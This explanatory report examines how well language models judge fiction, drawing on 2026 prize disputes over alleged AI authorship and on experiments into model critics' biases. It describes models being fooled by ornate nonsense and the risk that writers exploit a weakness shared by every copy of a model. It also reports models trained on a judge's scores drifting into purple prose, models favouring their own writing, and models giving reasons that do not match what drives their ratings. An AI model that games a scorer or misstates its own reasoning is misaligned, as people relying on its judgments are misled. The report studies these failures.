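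GPT-4o still gave the novel's plot 3.5 out of 5. Yang and Jin found that many of the models focused on a book's strengths and gave good scores to novels that readers thought were poor. When Yang and Jin asked for both strengths and weaknesses, the models became too critical.

### What NovelCritique learned

NovelCritique is a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Yang and Jin trained it on 176,000 reviews of the 450 novels not in the test. They chose each book's reviews to match the full spread of its star ratings, so that people with extreme opinions didn't dominate, and adjusted for unusually harsh or generous reviewers.

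Training raised NovelCritique's agreement with Goodreads ratings from 0.12 to 0.28. NovelCritique had learned from the same kind of readers who supplied the test ratings, while GPT-4o had received only definitions of the eight qualities, so the result doesn't make NovelCritique a better critic in general. The models trained on LitBench had a similar advantage on Reddit votes but lost it when experts made the choices.

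Some of NovelCritique's success may come from each book's title, genres and premise, which every judge also received, rather than from its text. If Goodreads users tend to rate some genres or series higher than others, a model could learn this from 450 novels and rank new ones fairly well without considering their quality. Yang and Jin's published comparisons don't include a judge that received only the title, genres and premise, which would show how large this effect is.

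NovelCritique's reviews raise the same doubt. One complained that *Remedial Magic* felt "overly long and repetitive", which a reader can judge only by reading the whole book. The model may have learned that readers often make this complaint about novels with similar plots. If so, it would be useful for predicting reviews, and perhaps for marketing, but an author couldn't rely on it to find the chapters that drag.

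### Screening submissions

A publisher, agent or magazine could use a model critic to decide which submissions a person reads. Companies sell software for this purpose, including the product that worried agents at the Frankfurt book fair, but a product launch doesn't show that anyone relies on the software.

The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) includes a statement from May 2026 that the organisers use no AI to judge stories at any stage. They also didn't use AI checkers, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, because giving them unpublished work would raise questions of consent and artistic ownership. The same objection would apply to asking a language model to critique the work. A month later, Razmi Farook, the foundation's director-general, announced that the foundation had begun discussing the appropriate use of checkers with other organisations.

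According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), a team of readers and then a panel of five judges cut the prize's 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five. Suppose a model had chosen the 200 instead, and agreed with the judges about as well as NovelCritique agrees with Goodreads. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, about 1.5 of the judges' five favourite stories would survive on average. With GPT-4o's best agreement, 0.6 would survive. Choosing 200 entries at random would keep 0.13, so the model would do much better than chance but still lose most of the stories the judges wanted.

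These figures are based on the unproven assumption that a model would agree with prize judges about short stories as closely as it agrees with Goodreads users about novels. They are also based on the assumption that the judges' preferences are a fixed standard, which the 2026 disputes give some reason to question.

### Three disputed prizes

#### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the prize's Caribbean regional award for "The Serpent in the Grove", a story about a farmer who tries to kill his wife. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* quotes the region's judge, Sharma Taylor, who found the language "precise yet richly evocative" and admired its economy. It also quotes lines that readers thought vague or incomprehensible, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink."

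A Straits Times columnist who had judged literary prizes sided with the readers. In *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’*, the columnist mocked a description of a woman as "big in the way of women who never apologise to furniture" and called the story a failure whoever wrote it. The columnist thought the story's quality mattered more than whether AI had written it, and found the judges' choice hard to understand.

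Much of the public argument was about whether AI wrote the story. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, ran it through the AI-text detector Pangram, which classified all of it as machine-written. Pangram also flagged two other regional winners. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that Nazir denied using AI and said childhood memories had inspired the story. One of the other two winners also denied the allegation, and the other had not responded when KBC published its report.

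*Granta* published the winning stories but had no part in choosing them. Its publisher gave Nazir's story to Anthropic's Claude, which concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". A chatbot's opinion about authorship is weak evidence, and the magazine kept the stories online while waiting for more definite evidence. It later ended its partnership with the prize.

The foundation spent a month investigating. According to *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), it spoke with all the regional winners and reviewed their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the stories. Nazir then won the overall prize. The chair of the judges, the novelist Louise Doughty, called his story original, poetic and deeply moving (Tashfia, 2026, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following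 AI review*). The foundation stands by its decision but has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January 2027 while it reviews its rules (The Guardian Nigeria, 2026, *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*).

#### Harper's Bazaar UK

A six-member panel that included the novelist Ruth Ozeki chose "Back and Forth" as the winner of the magazine's short-story competition. After the magazine posted the story in June, readers reported that Pangram had classified all of it as machine-written. The allegation rests on a detector's score and remains unproven, though UnHerd (2026) treated it as established. In July, the newsletter jansplaining observed in *letter from a reader 7726* that none of the judges appeared to have commented publicly on the allegation.

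#### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter", about a father whose obsession with exotic fish deepens his family's money troubles. Days later, Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story. The magazine later added that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winning stories as human-written.

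Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life. When some people contrasted it with his earlier work, he replied that writers don't work from "a single fixed template" and can improve a great deal in five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. *African writing award probe finds 'no evidence' winning story was AI generated* (Fleming, 2026) reports that they also had an independent digital forensics investigator analyse his drafts. The investigation found that he had spent 27 hours in total on the story. In November the organisers confirmed the award and declared the matter closed. *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Author of AI Writing Allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that publishers and shortlisted writers will have to make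 declarations about AI in future.

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) presents both sides of a wider argument about bias. Ellah Wakatama, the chair of the Caine Prize, called the accusations against Black writers racism. A 2023 study found that many detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native speakers of English, but most studies of Pangram, a later detector, have not found this problem. Bias could also affect which writers people choose to test, and a more accurate detector wouldn't correct that.

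A similar dispute involved a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. In September the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, investigated the book and removed it from their longlist. Orélien denies using AI.

### What the disputes reveal about expert judgment

In the Commonwealth case, people with experience of judging fiction reached opposite conclusions about the same sentences. Taylor found them precise, while the columnist found them nonsensical. A model would therefore agree with some experienced readers whether it praised or rejected Nazir's line about furniture.

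A prize result shows little of this disagreement. Farook states that at least seven people read each winning Commonwealth story, but the panel chose the winners collectively, and whether anyone objected is not clear from the announcement. Approvals from seven people over successive rounds also provide less information than seven independent scores, because the later readers know that the earlier ones approved of the story.

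The critics' reactions are no better as a standard. The Commonwealth judges read the stories without the authors' names and before any allegation, while many later readers already knew that a detector had flagged the stories. Mollick suspected Nazir's story before he tested it, but others may have found the prose mechanical because they expected to.

There is also a dispute about what the judges reward. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) discusses the charge that the prize's stories follow a postcolonial formula. If a panel did favour a familiar literary style, a model that favoured the same style would agree with the panel for reasons unrelated to originality. Lay readers, who often like machine-written stories, might agree with the panel too.

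### Why a list of winners can't measure agreement

None of these disputes tested a model as a critic. Pangram's results and Claude's opinion of Nazir's story concerned authorship, while the judges had decided which stories were best. A panel could be right that a story is good even if a detector is right that a machine wrote it. In the experiment with imitations of famous authors, MFA-trained readers often preferred the machine's passage once the model had been trained on an author's complete works.

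Asking a model to score only the winning stories wouldn't solve the problem, because the panel approved all of them. Kappa would be 0 whether the model approved one of the five Commonwealth winners or four. If it approved all five, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

To measure agreement, researchers would also need the panel's opinions of the losing stories, and the prize has published no scores for them. Researchers also cannot use these cases to estimate how often panels choose stories that other readers consider mechanical. The cases became news because a detector had flagged the winner, so prizes whose winners nobody tested or questioned are missing from the sample.

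## Experiments on what model critics reward

Experiments only partly support the common complaint that model critics reward fluent, conventional prose. One model judge gave lower scores to stories with less predictable wording, but this may only reflect its preference for machine-written stories. OpenAI's models gave high ratings to ornate, nearly meaningless sentences whose wording was far from predictable. Models also judge a passage more harshly when it is labeled as AI-written, which works against any preference for machine-written prose.

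### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a story about a man waiting for a call from a hospital could end with either "He washed the cup again" or "The silence hummed like a wound that had forgotten its name." A model critic might prefer the second line for several reasons. It may favor the line because language models often write similar sentences, or because the simile and solemn vocabulary make it look literary. The critic's prompt may have named a respected author. Or the line may be more predictable than it looks, which researchers would have to measure.

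| Explanation | What should raise a score | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A taste for predictable text | Wording that a language model can easily predict | High scores for very unpredictable text |
| A taste for machine-like text | Wording typical of language models, even if readers like human writing as much | No preference for machine text when the author is hidden |
| A taste for outward marks of literariness | Figurative, grand or technical language, even if it makes no sense | Low scores for ornate nonsense |
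| A response to the named author | A label that says a person wrote the text | The same score whoever the label names |

The same judge could have more than one of these tendencies. Machine prose is often predictable, for example, so a preference for machine prose would produce many of the same scores as a preference for predictable prose. The most useful experiments test cases where two explanations predict different results.

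### Predictable wording

Tutone and colleagues found that their judge favoured machine-written stories, although readers liked them about as much as human ones. They compared the judge's scores with each story's perplexity, a measure of unexpected wording. A perplexity of 20 means that a language model's predictions of what came next were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely options.

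All eleven of the judge's scores tended to be lower for stories with higher perplexity. The correlations were weak for surprise and overall creativity, and moderate for originality and novelty. This looks like strong support for the complaint, since the judge tended to rate stories with less predictable wording as less original.

The paper is inconsistent about which model supplied the perplexities. The results section says it was the judge itself, Llama 3.3 70B, but the methods section names Llama 3 8B, a smaller model not trained to follow instructions. This matters because the paper concludes that the judge's scores for surprise conflict with its own internal uncertainty. If the perplexities came from the smaller model, they don't measure the judge's uncertainty.

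It matters less when asking whether the judge favours predictable prose, because models tend to agree about which texts are predictable. *Perplexing Canon* (Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of 9,089 novels with three models and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the models' scores. But those models shared a design, so two versions of Llama with different training might agree less.

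#### The effect of mixing human and machine stories

A more serious problem is that Tutone and colleagues' correlations pool human and machine stories. Suppose that every machine story was more predictable than every human one, and that the judge gave 25 of the 100 human stories less than 5 for originality. It gave all the machine stories exactly 5. Even if predictability made no difference to scores within either group, the correlation across all 200 stories would be about −0.33. A judge that scored machine stories higher for some other reason would therefore appear to penalize unpredictable wording.

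The results for each group separately are less clear. Among the human stories, the judge's scores tended to fall as perplexity rose, but the readers' scores fell too, especially for fluency and effectiveness. A forum story can be unpredictable because it is inventive or because it is garbled, so lower scores for the least predictable ones aren't necessarily a mistake.

Among the machine stories, the correlation between perplexity and the judge's scores was very weak and positive, whereas a preference for predictable text would produce a negative one. This result is also weak evidence, because the judge's averages for the machine stories were 4.9 or higher on ten of the eleven qualities, which left little variation for perplexity to explain.

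Tutone and colleagues also measured how repetitive the stories' grammar was, by reducing each story to its parts of speech and compressing the result. Among the human stories, both the readers and the judge tended to give higher scores to those with more repetitive grammar. They may prefer conventional sentences, but longer texts usually compress better, so the repetitive stories may just have been longer. Readers could well have found longer stories more elaborate.

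#### Canonical novels are less predictable

A critic that preferred predictable wording would often disagree with the people who decide which novels are worth studying. Wu and colleagues classed 745 of their novels as canonical, using the Norton anthologies, university reading lists, Penguin's classics series, and the winners and finalists of major prizes. For GPT-2 XL, the largest of their three models, average perplexity, which is higher when wording is less predictable, was 21.8 on the canonical novels and 17.7 on the other 8,344.

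The models could have read some of these novels in training, which would make the novels seem more predictable. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one of the three models from scratch on only news articles, and found the same pattern. Its average perplexity was 85 for novels in the anthologies, reading lists and classics series, 73 for the prize novels, and 64 for bestsellers. The bestsellers' average was slightly lower than that of other novels outside the canon. Canonical novels also had a more varied vocabulary and used more nouns and adjectives per verb.

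The groups' scores overlap a good deal despite the difference in averages, as the canonical novels' perplexities under GPT-2 XL had a standard deviation of nearly 11. High perplexity can have several causes. James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* had the highest of all, but *Nights with Uncle Remus* also scored high, largely because of its phonetic spelling of dialect. Wu and colleagues also didn't account for publication dates, which ranged from 1880 to 2000. An older book may be less predictable to a model trained on recent text because the language has changed.

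The study shows which novels a critic that favours predictable wording would penalise. It can't show whether model critics favour such wording, because none scored these novels.

### Machine prose in general, or the judge's own

The term "self-preference" can refer to a model's preference for its own writing or, more loosely, for machine writing in general. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied the first kind using summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 distinguished their own summaries from others with better-than-chance accuracy. When further training improved this ability, the models also favoured their own summaries more strongly. A news summary leaves little room for voice or invention, so the result may not apply to fiction.

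Tutone and colleagues used a judge that wrote none of the stories it rated, so their experiment can't show whether the judge would have favoured its own stories even more than other machine prose.

Measuring a model's preference for its own work would require separating it from the quality of the work. If a model preferred its own passages to human ones 62% of the time, and other models preferred the same passages 55% of the time, self-preference could account for only the extra 7 percentage points. The best design would therefore have every model, as well as readers, judge every model's writing.

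*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) provides evidence against a universal preference for machine prose. The experiment used *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. In the story, a man argues with another passenger on a bus, and a friend later gives him advice about his clothes. Haverals and Martin chose 30 of the exercises in English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney. They then had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in each of the 30 styles.

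People and models then chose whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched the named style. When neither passage had an author's name, 13 models chose GPT-4's 49.4% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. People chose it 55.3% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. On these passages, the models chose machine prose slightly less often than people did.

This result seems to conflict with Tutone and colleagues' finding, but the tasks were different. Matching a style is a narrower test than being original or moving, and some of the styles depend on formal rules that a judge can check. Some of the models may also have been trained on Queneau's book, which could have biased them toward his passages. The 49.4% average could also combine models that preferred Queneau with models that preferred GPT-4.

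The age and quality of the machine prose may matter as well. In the experiment with the GrAImes questionnaire, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave magazine fiction higher average scores than stories by models from 2023. Whether a model critic prefers machine prose therefore depends on the critic and the texts.

### High ratings for ornate near-nonsense

Predictable text and literary-looking text are hard to separate in ordinary stories. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, separated them by making a simple text progressively stranger. He had OpenAI's models rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*.

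He started with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then produced many variations by adding words from categories such as parts and functions of the body, film noir atmosphere, and technical jargon. At an early step, a reader can still tell what is happening, as in this invented example: "Rain bled down the street, and the camera's firmware watched him pass."

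A reader can't make sense of the most extreme versions of the text. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with "Photons whispering prayers". The models rated it highly, and Heilig reports that they consistently rated "nonsense" above plainer text, even when they reasoned before answering. He tested models from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time.

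#### Why this isn't a taste for conventional prose

If the models had preferred only predictable wording, they should have clearly favoured the sentence about a man walking down the street in the rain. Almost any reader could guess "street" after "The man walked down the", but very few would guess that a corpus would haemorrhage, or do so through a cryptographic hash. The corpus sentence isn't fluent either, since it leaves out articles that ordinary English requires.

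Heilig's nonsense is conventional in a different way. The combination is new, but many of its elements, such as voids, hums and whispered prayers, are common in writing that tries hard to sound profound. A judge could reward them without working out whether they mean anything together. Such a judge might dislike an unusual sentence in plain words, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a professional writer judged creative in the study by Saakyan and colleagues. In the same study, GPT-5 matched few of the writers' marks on expressions that didn't fit their context, and assessing Heilig's nonsense requires that kind of judgment.

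This explanation also fits some results from training models on a judge's scores. Rajendhran and colleagues found that models trained to raise a judge's scores drifted into purple prose. A model that learned only to be predictable would have become blander instead. Heilig reports that an effect like the one he found can pass through several versions of a model when companies use models to judge other models' work.

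#### What the experiment leaves open

Heilig's research had not been peer-reviewed when The Star reported on it, and the article doesn't give the scores or the number of trials. A rise from 5 to 6 would be much less worrying than a rise from 3 to 9. Heilig tested only OpenAI models, so the experiment shows nothing about Claude or Gemini.

The sentences also had no story around them, so a model may have treated the strangest ones as experimental poetry, where missing articles and clashing images can be deliberate. After Heilig published details of a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT began calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He inferred that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases could also have reached later models through ordinary training data. Either way, researchers would need new sentences to test later models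 fairly.

Nonsense made from plain words would be a useful comparison. "The street walked the rain, and a camera was under Tuesday" makes no more sense than the sentence about Goetterdaemmerung, but has none of its literary vocabulary. If models rated both sentences highly, they would be failing to detect nonsense of any kind. If they rated only the Goetterdaemmerung sentence highly, its vocabulary would be the likely cause.

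Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that he asked the models to evaluate. This changed their responses, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Literary-sounding language therefore doesn't always improve a model's evaluation, at least outside fiction.

*What is Good?* (2026) weakened the vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure of literary passages and measured how a model's ratings changed. The ratings depended mainly on structural features and less on vocabulary, which suggests that impressive words alone do not explain a high score.

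The two results are compatible. A skilled author's passage keeps its sentence structure after a researcher replaces the unusual words, so a judge still has evidence that the writing is literary. Heilig's plain sentences had little literary structure, so the added words had more influence. Some of his versions also changed the grammar, which could have contributed to the higher scores.

*What is Good?* also finds that the reasons models give for their ratings don't always match what affects those ratings. A critique might praise a passage's precise vocabulary even though replacing that vocabulary would hardly change the rating. Asking a model why it rated a sentence highly is therefore a poor way to choose among the four explanations.

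### The name on the passage

The clearest evidence concerns the named author, because an experimenter can change a name without changing the text. Haverals and Martin showed some judges the correct author names for each pair of passages and others the names swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's. Each person saw only one kind of label, which made the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. The 556 people each judged five pairs, and the 13 models judged every pair several times.

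| Labels on the two passages | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| No authors named | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Changing the label affected models 2.5 times as much as it affected people. Every model favoured the passage with the human label, and did so more strongly than people did on average. If preferences were centred on 50%, the smallest effect, for Llama 4 Maverick, would be a swing from about 40% to 60%, and the largest, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a swing from about 16% to 84%.

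Queneau's fame can't explain this effect. The original labels gave him an advantage, since they named a celebrated author and his translator on one side and GPT-4 on the other. But Haverals and Martin found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment on models with the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and again with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". These experiments compare people with AI, so they don't show whether models would also favour a famous novelist over an unknown one.

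In a larger version, 14 models each wrote passages in all 30 styles and judged every passage. Labeling a passage as human-written increased its chances of being preferred by an average of 25.8 percentage points, whichever model had written it. Haverals and Martin also found that judges counted the same feature for or against a passage depending on its supposed author.

#### Whole stories with a changed label

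Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found the same tendency in ratings of whole stories. They used ChatGPT to write three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and a small version of Llama 3.1 then rated the stories on a questionnaire, with each story labelled as the work of a person, an AI, or a person working with an AI. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times for each combination of story and label, which gave 3,600 responses.

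| Question | Scale | Human author | AI author | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it beautiful? | 1 to 7 | 5.34 | 4.92 | 5.25 |
| Is it exciting? | 1 to 7 | 3.21 | 2.55 | 3.14 |
| Is it boring? | 1 to 7 | 1.17 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| Could it win a literary prize? | 1 to 5 | 3.09 | 2.35 | 2.71 |
| Would critics consider it important? | 1 to 5 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 2.72 |
| Should schools teach it? | 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 3.64 | 3.90 |

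The label affected answers about prizes and critics more than answers about beauty. The difference between the human and AI labels was nearly a fifth of the scale's range for winning a prize, but about 7% for beauty. Some of the effect may be accurate prediction, since prize juries and critics do object to AI authorship, as the disputes of 2026 show. A model could lower its estimate of a story's chances without rating the story itself lower. But accurate prediction wouldn't explain why the same story was also rated less beautiful and more boring under the AI label.

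The models' answers to yes-or-no questions about the content hardly changed with the label. For example, they reported violence in 33% of responses with the human label and 31% with the AI label. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that clear criteria leave less room for the author's identity to matter. If so, narrow questions about craft, such as those in the TTCW, may be less vulnerable to label effects than a request for an overall rating. The TTCW's questions still require plenty of judgment, though, so this would need testing.

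The 3,600 responses are weaker evidence than 3,600 independent judgments would be, because they come from four models reading three stories. Repeating a question 100 times shows only how consistently a model answers it. The differences for GPT-4o mini were often not statistically significant. All the stories were machine-written in one comic style, and no people rated them for comparison.

#### Labels and the preference for machine stories

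Tutone and colleagues didn't tell their judge who wrote the stories, so its preference for machine stories can't have been a response to the author's name. If anything, a label would have reduced the preference. The same model could therefore rank a machine-written story first when the stories were anonymous and mark it down once its author was known. Studies of model critics need to report whether the prompt identified the author, even if only by mentioning that some of the stories came from AI.

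Removing the names may not remove the effect for the experts, because trained readers often recognise machine prose. If a reader marks a story down for this reason, a model that doesn't recognise the style will disagree, even if they would otherwise have agreed about the story's faults.

### Whether people have the same blind spots

Henry Shevlin, associate director of Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, accepted that Heilig had found a way to "short circuit" a model's judgment, but told reporters it wasn't clear to him that people are very different. He argued that almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots, so we should expect language models to have them too.

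A study of lay readers supports him on two of the four explanations. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested 2,587 people in the United States in *Bot or not* (2026). The Indian Express reports that they used three stories from established literary journals and three similar ones written with ChatGPT. In the first of three experiments, readers judged the machine-written stories better and more absorbing. They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, whoever the author really was. Sears and Weisberg concluded that people "prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse".

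In the other two experiments, people read two stories and guessed which one a human had written. Only 39.4% were right in one experiment. In the other, some months later, 52% were right, which is about what chance would produce. People who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. They may have enjoyed the machine's story more and assumed that the better story must be human.

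The researchers suggest that readers preferred the machine stories because they were more fluent, easier to understand and more cheerful. Training on huge amounts of text may also smooth out the quirks of individual writers. Lay readers may therefore have the taste for smooth, conventional prose that people often attribute to models. But with only three stories of each kind, the preference could depend on which ones the researchers chose. Each story took about five minutes to read, so the result may not apply to longer fiction.

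A model can agree with lay readers without sharing experts' judgment. MFA-trained readers chose prompted machine imitations over human ones only 27% of the time, while general readers chose them 57% of the time. A model that misses the same flaws as lay readers may predict sales or votes quite well and still be a poor substitute for an editor. The Star reports no human ratings of Heilig's nonsense sentences, so it is unclear how many people would be impressed by them.

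Even if a model and a person were equally likely to make a mistake, relying on the model could be riskier. Suppose a piece of ornate nonsense has a 30% chance of fooling any one reader. If five readers judge it independently, the chance that it fools a majority is only about 16%. Five copies of one model are likely to share a weakness, so using five may add almost no protection. Human readers aren't fully independent either, especially if they trained together or discuss the text, but their mistakes are less likely to be identical.

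A shared weakness is also easier to exploit, because a writer who finds wording that one copy of a model rates highly can use it on every copy. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals' use of language models to review submissions, could be "ripe for exploitation". A magazine that screened stories with a single model would face the same risk.
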